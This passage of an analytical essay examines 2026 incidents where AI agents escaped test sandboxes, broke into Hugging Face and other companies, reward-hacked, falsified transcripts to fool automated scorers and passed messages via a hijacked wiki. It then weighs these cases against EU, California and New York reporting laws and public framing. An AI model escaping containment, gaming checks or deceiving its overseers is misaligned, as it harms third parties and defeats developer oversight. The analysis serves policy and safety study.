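Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did far better than Mythos 5 on both measures. The sandbox results improve fairly steadily across generations, but on severe harm the two newest models did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The fall in severe harm from about 80% to about 30% is therefore mostly because Mythos 5 did unusually badly. In the numerical example, a fall from 82% to 33% would offset about six months of growth.

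The percentages are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were in some way fake. Anthropic also warns against reading much into the exact order of the models.

Anthropic has not confirmed why Mythos 5 did so badly, but it thinks one training decision probably contributed. It had trained one version on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released another version, trained without those tasks, because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. But in tests at the time, it had found only a small difference in behavior between the two versions, and it suspects that reward hacking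 learned from flawed training tasks is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to escape a sandbox. AISI also attributes the differences in cheating between models largely to how developers train them. Better training can therefore lower the overstepping rate, but companies may be tempted to skip some of it if it seems to make a model less convenient to use.

A third scenario copied parts of the Hugging Face attack but made the technical steps easy, to test willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. In this experiment, training a model to chase test scores led it to attack, so the explanation that a model "only wanted to pass the test" is less reassuring than people usually intend.

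### Hostile models and resistance to repair

A harmless motive matters when developers try to retrain a model. A model that wanted to do damage, or to keep its goals, would have a reason to resist retraining, and it might behave well under observation and wait. A model that only wants to finish its tasks has little reason to mind becoming more careful. When Anthropic took a half-trained Mythos 5 and continued its training with more exercises in respecting limits, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. However, a model determined to resist retraining might have faked the same improvement.

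But a model without hostile motives can still interfere with attempts to correct it. Developers correct models using scores, logs and monitors, and a model pursuing a high score has a reason to tamper with all three. METR found that the Hugging Face agents frequently reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, though only rarely and weakly about how to evade people. Training can also reinforce cheating that works. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack and found that the process had reinforced complex cheating, which increased as the run went on. Nobody noticed in time to prevent the break-in. An honest aim of doing well on the tests didn't help, because the tests were rewarding the wrong behavior.

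### Failures without a goal

Perhaps it is a mistake to explain these events by goals at all. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent tendency toward a particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. A model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. If squared bias is 0.09 and variance is 0.01, incoherence is 10%, and the model looks like something that steadily pursues the wrong objective. If those values are swapped, incoherence is 90%, and the model's failures look more like industrial accidents. In one artificial setting, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. If that holds more widely, instrumental convergence may be a poor guide to advanced systems, because it assumes an agent that sticks to a goal.

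The 2026 incidents include both incoherent and consistent behavior. The Hugging Face agents often got in one another's way. OpenAI quotes one agent's complaint that another's software was blocking its group's work and that the software's owner had ignored requests to pause. In AISI's July test, most runs involved no unsanctioned action. But Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs, and hundreds of agents converged on Hugging Face within about a day. By the paper's measure, failures that repeat this consistently are closer to bias.

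Even if models overstep out of incoherence, that wouldn't justify relying on a harmless motive. The formula for expected harm includes how often a model oversteps, regardless of whether the cause is a goal or confusion. Accidents also do more damage when the system is more powerful. Incoherence should reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, since a long attack fails if the attacker keeps changing plans. That would be a significant protection, but the record so far gives little reason to count on it. Mythos 5 kept returning to a single plan through nearly 1,900 actions, most of them spent on the tedious work of registering an account.

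## What reporting laws count as serious

A reporting law sets how serious an incident must be before a company has to tell the government about it. Below that threshold, the company can decide for itself whether to report. The European Union, California and New York have each set a threshold for incidents involving advanced AI models. Nearly all of their criteria depend on harm, and only one depends on anything like a model's intent.

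### The EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
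- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition doesn't mention the intent of the system or of anyone else. It resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident but is stricter, mostly because it adds the word "serious". A near miss doesn't qualify, because one of the listed results must have happened.

Laws on reporting serious incidents cover two groups of companies. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers therefore probably don't have to report under Article 73 yet.

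Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. These rules took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement starting on August 2, 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu. Fines can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

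Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily, does:

| Result | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

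The deadlines make more sense as estimates of how quickly a problem could spread than as measures of severity, since a company has longer to report a death than a hacked computer system. Under the Code, the deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired around July 25.

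The cybersecurity category fits the 2026 break-ins best, but it isn't one of the results in Article 3(49), so a company could argue that a breach without serious harm isn't a serious incident and has no reporting deadline. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies another gap: Article 55's duties begin only when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI never released the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5% of the attacking agents, so the duties might apply through that model if OpenAI was already offering it in the EU.

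The Act also leaves companies to work out what "serious" means. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes broad industry criticism that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on the definition for high-risk systems, but the draft doesn't cover the reporting duty for general-purpose models. The fundamental-rights category is especially hard to use because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, a developer would first have to identify every relevant obligation, decide what would breach it, and find signs of a breach in its own data.

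### California's four triggers

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Any of four events counts:

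1. **Weights:** someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm.
3. **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception:** a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

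The first three triggers apply only after harm has happened. If a thief copied a model capable of designing a biological weapon, the trigger for model weights would not apply until somebody was hurt.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

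This last phrase seems to bring in intent, because murder and theft normally require a particular state of mind. Suppose an agent empties a real bank account because it thinks the bank is part of a simulation. A person who sincerely believed the money was imaginary would have a good defense to a charge of theft. The agent's conduct may therefore not be theft if the imaginary human in the statute shares the agent's beliefs, but it probably is if the statute compares only outward conduct. The word "conduct" favors the second reading, but the text is ambiguous.

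The problem hardly arises for break-ins, because the statute lists cyberattacks separately instead of comparing them to human crimes. It doesn't define "cyberattack", but a harmless motive makes no difference on either reading.

Intent matters much more for the deception trigger. A model that leaves a false record by mistake hasn't obviously used a deceptive technique *to subvert* anything. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that it was unclear whether the Hugging Face attack met this trigger. The agents could be seen as deceiving OpenAI by trying to complete its test with stolen information, or as simply using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

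METR's later evidence of falsified transcripts and plans to fool the automated scorer strengthened the case for deception. But someone would still have to show that the scorer was part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring".

Sources also disagree about whether the exception for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, since the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself.

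The requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. The trigger doesn't require those losses to have happened, but a company would have to explain how this attack made them more likely.

### New York's law and a federal bill

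New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally tied its definition to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced that threshold with California's four triggers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it does not cover the summer's incidents.

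New York gives developers less time to report than California does, and less room to wait for certainty. They must report within 72 hours of deciding that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count toward the $1 billion of damage that can make an event a catastrophe under the Act.

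The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closer to grading by intent. It would have the US Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. The definition that Stix and colleagues quote includes scenarios in which a system disobeys its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond its intended scope, subverts oversight, or "pursues goals that are different from those intended". Any one of these is enough, so a system with the intended goal can still qualify. For example, an agent that breaks into a company to pass its developer's test may have the intended goal but has gone beyond its intended scope.

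The list ends with a system that otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". If those words apply only to the final item, any broken rule is a loss of control, including events that Apollo Research would call mere deviations. If they apply to the whole list, almost nothing that has happened so far would count as one.

### Three incidents under each definition

No court has ruled on these questions, and California has stated its view only on the Hugging Face attack. The other entries come from applying each text's wording to the known facts.

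| Definition | Hugging Face (OpenAI models) | Mythos 5's malicious package (Anthropic) | UK AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear: real losses, but perhaps not "serious" ones, and the main model was unreleased | Unclear: the model entered a real company's database, but the known harm was small | Probably not reportable: no known real-world harm |
| California SB 53 | Not reportable, according to the state, though the deception trigger is arguable | Not reportable: no deaths or injuries, and Anthropic found no concealment | Probably not reportable: no known harm, and the agent mainly deceived outsiders, not its developer |
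| New York RAISE Act | Not in force; the triggers match California's | Not in force; the triggers match California's | Not in force; the triggers match California's |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (no duty on companies to report) | Loss of control on the broad reading only | Loss of control on the broad reading only | Loss of control on the broad reading only |

Some lawyers would fill in the first row differently. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

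In the British test, the agent created false identities and edited its activity to look harmless, which is much more obviously deceptive than anything Anthropic found in the Mythos 5 case. But the deception trigger covers only deception of the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI developed the models, AISI ran the test, and the people the agent tried to fool were mostly volunteers on GitHub. The statute therefore leaves out some of the clearest deception of the summer.

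### What the companies reported

The public record contains no formal report under any of these laws for the three incidents in the table, but someone may still have filed one. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymized and combined information.

There is good evidence that California received no mandatory report about the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this could mean anything from a phone call to a full report.

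The European record is similar. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. But Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

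The Commission has confirmed one formal report from OpenAI, about a less damaging event. OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay". A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had been in contact about another case, RubyGems, but had not filed a formal report.

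These cases don't show a consistent threshold. A company might file a report to be cautious, and the Commission has emphasized that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. But if companies report a wiki full of messages and there is no visible report of a break-in at a real company, the number of reports will be a poor measure of how much harm AI systems are doing.

California has since used other laws. On November 16, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safety practices. These claims concern what the company knew and did, so Bonta can pursue them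 without proving what the agents intended.

### Warnings that come before harm

The main criticism of laws that require confirmed harm is that they collect information too late. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only deaths and billion-dollar losses, the government will probably have heard about them already. The deception trigger avoids this problem, but a company must decide whether its model deceived it, and whether the deception increased catastrophic risk, before it has to report anything. Reports are partly meant to help answer such questions.

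A 15-day deadline makes this worse, because it would have expired while Anthropic still largely accepted its models' explanations. The company took from late July until September to conclude that the models' reasoning was biased. New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps because developers don't need to be certain, but they must still have reason to believe that there was deception and that it increased catastrophic risk.

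Under the World Health Organization's regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue for similar treatment of AI events when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The theft of a dangerous model could meet all three conditions.

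California's government defends the narrower approach. Its Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security problem. Limits help companies know when they are breaking the law, and they make officials less likely to overlook an important report among thousands of trivial ones. A count of deaths or dollars is also much easier to check than a claim about a model's purpose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed, so the legislature knew the thresholds were high.

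But a clear threshold can be lower. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, uses measurable criteria such as effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, disruption lasting over 24 hours, effects in at least two member states, and costs above €100,000. Gomez and colleagues contrast these with SB 53, under which a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall well below both the casualty and damage thresholds. The Hugging Face clean-up might have cost more than €100,000, but nobody has published the figure.

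Financial thresholds would still miss the AISI case, because the attack failed. For AI agents, it might be better to require a report whenever a model gains, or seriously attempts to gain, unauthorized access to a system outside its developer's control. A company can usually establish this from its logs without settling what the model believed or waiting for a damage estimate. Arnold and Llerena propose a broader duty to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. Their version would catch more warnings, but whether an event counts as "unexpected" would depend on what the company claims to have expected.

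Either rule would probably impose only a modest burden. SB 53 requires a report to contain little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Anthropic found only four serious incidents in its records, while California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even 80 brief reports from each large developer would be manageable, and officials could ask for more detail about the worrying ones.

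In reply to criticism of SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom's office said the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". However, the law's required annual review covers the definitions of frontier developers and frontier models, but not of critical safety incidents. Expanding that definition to less serious incidents would probably take new legislation. OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

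### The US government's cyber severity schema

Cybersecurity officials already have a way to consider intent without making it a condition for reporting. The White House published its *Cyber Incident Severity Schema* in 2016 so that federal agencies would describe attacks in the same terms. It rates incidents from level 0, which is inconsequential, to level 5, an emergency that imminently threatens lives, wide-scale critical infrastructure or the government's stability. The levels depend on how likely an incident is to affect public health and safety, national security, the economy and similar interests. Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant.

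Alongside the levels, the schema lists what responders have observed, from preparation for an attack to actual effects on the victim. It also lists options for the attacker's *intended consequence*, including causing physical damage, destroying data, making an important service unavailable, stealing sensitive information, committing a financial crime and causing a nuisance.

These options describe what the attacker intends to do to the victim. The schema has no entry for motives such as wanting to pass a test or pay off a debt. In the Hugging Face attack, the intended consequence was the theft of sensitive information. That label was correct when people thought the agents wanted the test's answers, and it remained correct after METR found that many of them wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. The overall level would probably be 1 or 2, because the attack was unlikely to have much effect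 on public safety or the national economy.

The intended consequence is most useful when an attack fails. In the AISI case, a responder could record that the agent had tried to steal GitHub credentials and plant malicious code, even though the maintainer refused the change and nobody lost anything. Those facts would help the responder decide which accounts to check and whom to warn. An agent's mistaken beliefs are harder to record. Mythos 5 apparently meant to steal data from a simulated company, and the schema cannot distinguish this from meaning to steal from a real one.

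## How incidents are described to the public

Most people learn about an AI incident from the company's announcement or from news stories based on it. Unlike a reporting form, an announcement has no required entries, so its writers decide how much to say about the damage, the model's motive and the company's mistakes.

### OpenAI's wording in July and August

OpenAI headed its July 21 statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Someone who read only the headline would not learn that one partner's models had broken into the other's servers. The text did explain this, and described the models as "hyperfocused". By August 26, OpenAI was calling the event a "warning shot" that "should never have occurred". Each phrase gives a reader only part of the picture:

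| OpenAI's phrase | Harm | Motive | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hyperfocused" on a "rather narrow testing goal" (July) | No information | A test result, nothing hostile | Attention goes to a trait of the models |
| "unprecedented cyber incident" (July) | New in kind, but of unstated size | No information | No information |
| "warning shot" (August) | Limited this time, perhaps worse next time | No information | No information |
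| "should never have occurred" (August) | No information | No information | Somebody could have prevented it |

Describing the models as "hyperfocused" makes the break-in sound like an excess of a good quality, since customers want a model that concentrates on its task. The July statement also disclosed that OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off, but describing the models this way attributes the attack to their character.

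"Warning shot" is a slightly odd term for what these agents did, because a warning shot is meant to miss and they hit a real company. It works better as a claim about the future. Transformer, an AI news site, had used the term for the attack in July, before OpenAI did. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI was also franker about its own part in its August statement. It listed monitoring that it had not extended to these tests, and conceded that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

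### The word "rogue"

OpenAI's July statement doesn't contain the word "rogue", but much of the coverage attributed the word to the company. AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) reported that OpenAI "blamed rogue AI models". NPR's headline was *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, and Scientific American's was *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.

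Critics then faulted OpenAI for the framing. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, summed up the company's message in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". His summary misrepresents OpenAI's word choice but reflects its sentence structure more fairly, because the models are the subject of almost every sentence about the attack. Willison calls the incident OpenAI's accidental attack, which makes the company the attacker without suggesting that it meant to attack anyone.

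Klingebiel also suggested that journalists on deadline repeat companies' framing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated "hyperfocused" and "extreme lengths" on the first day, although it attributed both phrases to OpenAI. The word "rogue" seems to have come from the newsrooms instead.

Experts disagreed about the word "rogue" partly because they used it to mean different things. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor, said in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Buckley considered their ability more significant than their motive, because they had combined several security holes across different systems and kept up a complex attack. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, likewise told Nolan (2026) that the model had never strayed from its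 fundamental goal, although Fortune headlined the article *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*.

Transformer called the attack "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control" because OpenAI had not wanted its models to hack Hugging Face, but they did it anyway. It compared the models to a student who would do anything to pass an exam, and did not claim that they were hostile. Buckley and Transformer could both be right, because Buckley was comparing the models' behavior with the goal they had been given, while Transformer was comparing it with what their developers wanted.

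Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, replied to the Live Science article in *Going rogue*. He accepted its facts but found the phrase "didn't go rogue" deeply misleading. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine causes a catastrophe by making as many paperclips as it can. That machine never abandons its assigned goal either, so it would not be rogue in Buckley's sense, but this would not reassure anyone.

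Evidence published in August weakened some of the July claims. Buckley could not have known that some agents had dropped their own tasks to serve the group, which is closer to having an agenda of their own. Ó hÉigeartaigh had seen no sign of an attempt to mislead anyone, but METR later found that agents had falsified parts of their own records to fool the automated scorer.

### Genies and open gates

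In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) uses the term "genie behavior" for doing what someone asks in a way they didn't expect or want. With this term, he avoids choosing between "rogue" and "obedient". When King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, his food and his daughter turned to gold too. The comparison shows how a system can do great harm without malice, and it implies that the person who made the wish is partly responsible.

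The description of an AI completing its task in an unwanted way fits some incidents better than others. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier read the prompt from a test by AISI, the British institute, and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. AISI, however, classed 19 of their actions as outside what it had allowed. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) also applies the description to the attack on Hugging Face. But some of the agents in that attack recognized that it was out of scope, many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI reports that the attack did not improve their scores.

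Other critics blamed the people who built the test. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," the social scientist Hannes Cools told NPR. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack. Klonick (2026) concluded in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". Buckley made a similar comparison, to a dog that runs to the park after a ball because its owner left the garden gate open.

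The image suits Anthropic's incidents, in which internet access was left on by mistake, better than OpenAI's, in which the agents had to break out. Still, OpenAI had resumed testing after one breach of the same server, which supports the charge of carelessness. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that the two explanations are compatible, because a company can be responsible for its models' behavior without fully controlling them.

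### What "no malice" does and does not imply

People who point out that a model meant no harm may be claiming that the model is not hostile, that the harm was small, or that nobody is to blame. Only the first claim follows from the model's lack of harmful intent.

Saying that a model had no malice means nearly the same thing as saying it was not hostile. Either claim is only as reliable as the evidence about the model's motive, and a model that is capable enough can be dangerous without being hostile.

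The size of the harm is a separate matter from the models' motive. Transformer judged that the Hugging Face attack had done no significant damage, based on what the models seemed to have taken. If the same agents had wiped thousands of public datasets while looking for the scorer, the harm would have been far greater, even though their motive was the same.

Blame doesn't follow from motive either, because people can be at fault through carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the June 27 alert, after which on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Whether that was reasonable depends on what they knew, not on the agents' intentions. If software can't deserve blame, there is more reason to examine the people who ran it. Buckley started from the models' lack of malice and concluded that the failure was human.

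### Experiments on how people judge machines

A harmless motive often softens public opinion of a person, but the largest set of experiments suggests that it helps a machine less. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, showed 5,904 people in the United States short stories about harmful or controversial acts. They randomly assigned each participant to a version in which either a person or a machine performed the act, with 150 to 200 people per version. For many of the stories, participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional the act was, and the researchers converted the ratings to scales from 0 to 1.

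They then fitted an equation to more than 27,000 responses:

wrongness = *a* × harm + *b* × intention + *c* × (harm × intention) + other terms

| Who acted | *a* (harm) | *b* (intention) | *c* (harm × intention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

Hidalgo and colleagues find that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. When a car swerved to avoid a falling tree and injured a pedestrian, participants forgave a human driver more readily than a machine. For an act that seems completely unintentional, going from no harm to extreme harm raises the judged wrongness of a machine's act by 0.345 and a person's by 0.182. For an extremely harmful act, going from no intention to full intention raises it by 0.135 for a machine and 0.350 for a person.

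Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* oversimplifies by describing intent as irrelevant for machines. Intent affected judgments of machines less than judgments of humans, but it still had an effect. Hidalgo and colleagues also admit to making a "heroic assumption" by treating harm and intention as fixed inputs, although telling participants that a machine had acted changed their ratings of both.

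A follow-up, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022), found much the same pattern in Britain, using answers from 625 people about nine stories. Participants gave more weight to harm than to intention when judging machines (coefficients of 0.334 and 0.216), and more to intention than to harm when judging humans (0.372 and 0.204). The researchers also varied how they described the machine. Participants who thought it could plan and act judged it more like a person, giving more weight to intention, but whether they thought it could feel made no such difference.

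An announcement that portrays models as determined planners could make readers care more about the models' intent, and so give more weight to a harmless motive. Nobody seems to have tested this on a real announcement.

The newest study is closer to the 2026 break-ins. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. They varied who had chosen the goal and the method, and asked for blame on a scale from 0 to 100:

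| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI sought power and chose hacking to get money | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants blamed the AI about equally whether it was pursuing a user's harmless goal or its own goal of gaining power. They blamed it much less when it was following an order to hack. So blame depended on whether the AI had chosen the harmful act, but hardly at all on why. With 52 to 56 people per version, the study could have missed a small effect of motive.

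When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, a person who chose to hack after an AI suggested making money got about 94 points of blame, 20 more than the AI had received for the same choice. But *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reviews evidence that people blame AI more than humans for self-driving car accidents and less in some other situations, so which gets more blame seems to depend on the setting.

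Carro and Lagnado also tested whether blaming the AI reduces the blame placed on its developer. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer and the AI as causes of the losses to about the same degree. Adding the developer to the story lowered ratings of the user but barely changed those of the AI. A company may therefore gain less than it hopes from stressing its model's independence. However, these participants knew about the skipped tests, and readers of an announcement can only consider such failures if somebody reports them.

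### Incentives behind the wording

Both kinds of wording can benefit a company. Describing a model's motive as harmless reassures customers that the product is not hostile, while describing the model as unstoppable advertises its capabilities. Klonick argues that OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement, and notes that the company enrolled Hugging Face in a program for using its models in cyber defense. She calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps sell its products. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, observed that OpenAI and Hugging Face both came out looking good.

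None of this shows that the account was false. Klonick says that OpenAI did not stage the attack, and Platformer calls the theory of a marketing stunt ridiculous, noting that OpenAI lost control of its models for days and that law enforcement became involved. Platformer also doubts that good publicity could make up for the danger of a model that OpenAI cannot control and that might break into more companies. The attack has since delayed OpenAI's research and led California to sue the company. Buckley advised separating the technical evidence from the marketing, which means checking a company's claims against records from the victim and outside investigators.

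The wording can also affect which laws people ask for. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. "Powerful AI systems can go rogue," Lieu said. Klonick objects that a kill switch is meant for an overly powerful machine, but the attack exposed weak containment, a lack of outside oversight and unclear liability. OpenAI could already stop its tests once it noticed the problem, so a switch alone would not have helped much. But the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, which Klonick also wants.

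### A rewritten announcement

Dubach recommends separating what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. OpenAI's July statement mixes them. It repeatedly mentions the models' purpose when describing the attack, with phrases such as "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", so a reader has to accept the motive along with the events.

The version below is an illustration, and OpenAI did not publish it. It uses only what the two companies had made public by July 21, apart from the inference about what could have followed.

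> During a cybersecurity test, our models escaped their sandbox and reached the internet. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown security holes to run commands on Hugging Face's production servers, and they took test solutions from a production database. Hugging Face has reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It has found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and is still checking whether the attack reached customer data. With enough access, the models could have read customers' private data or altered files that other people download, but we have not established how close they came to either. Hugging Face stopped the attack before we knew that our models were responsible. The models searched for the test solutions, which suggests that they were trying to do well on the test, and we have found no sign that they were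 trying to damage Hugging Face. This reading of their motive is preliminary and does not make the harm any smaller. We had told the models to attempt advanced attacks, left off the safeguards that we use in our products, and relied on a sandbox that failed. We do not yet know whether the models understood that they had no permission, whether they entered other companies' systems, or why we did not stop them sooner.

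OpenAI could have corrected each part of such a statement without changing the others. A week later, it would have added the four accounts on other services to the known harm. In August, it would have replaced the sentence about test solutions with METR's finding that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and added the June alert to the part about its own role. Anthropic would have needed to make a similar correction to its July report's account of what its models believed.

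A company's lawyers might object to the paragraph about the company's own role in the incident, since California's suit concerns what OpenAI knew and did. Without that paragraph, the announcement would still separate the harm from the motive, but it wouldn't tell readers about the missing safeguards.
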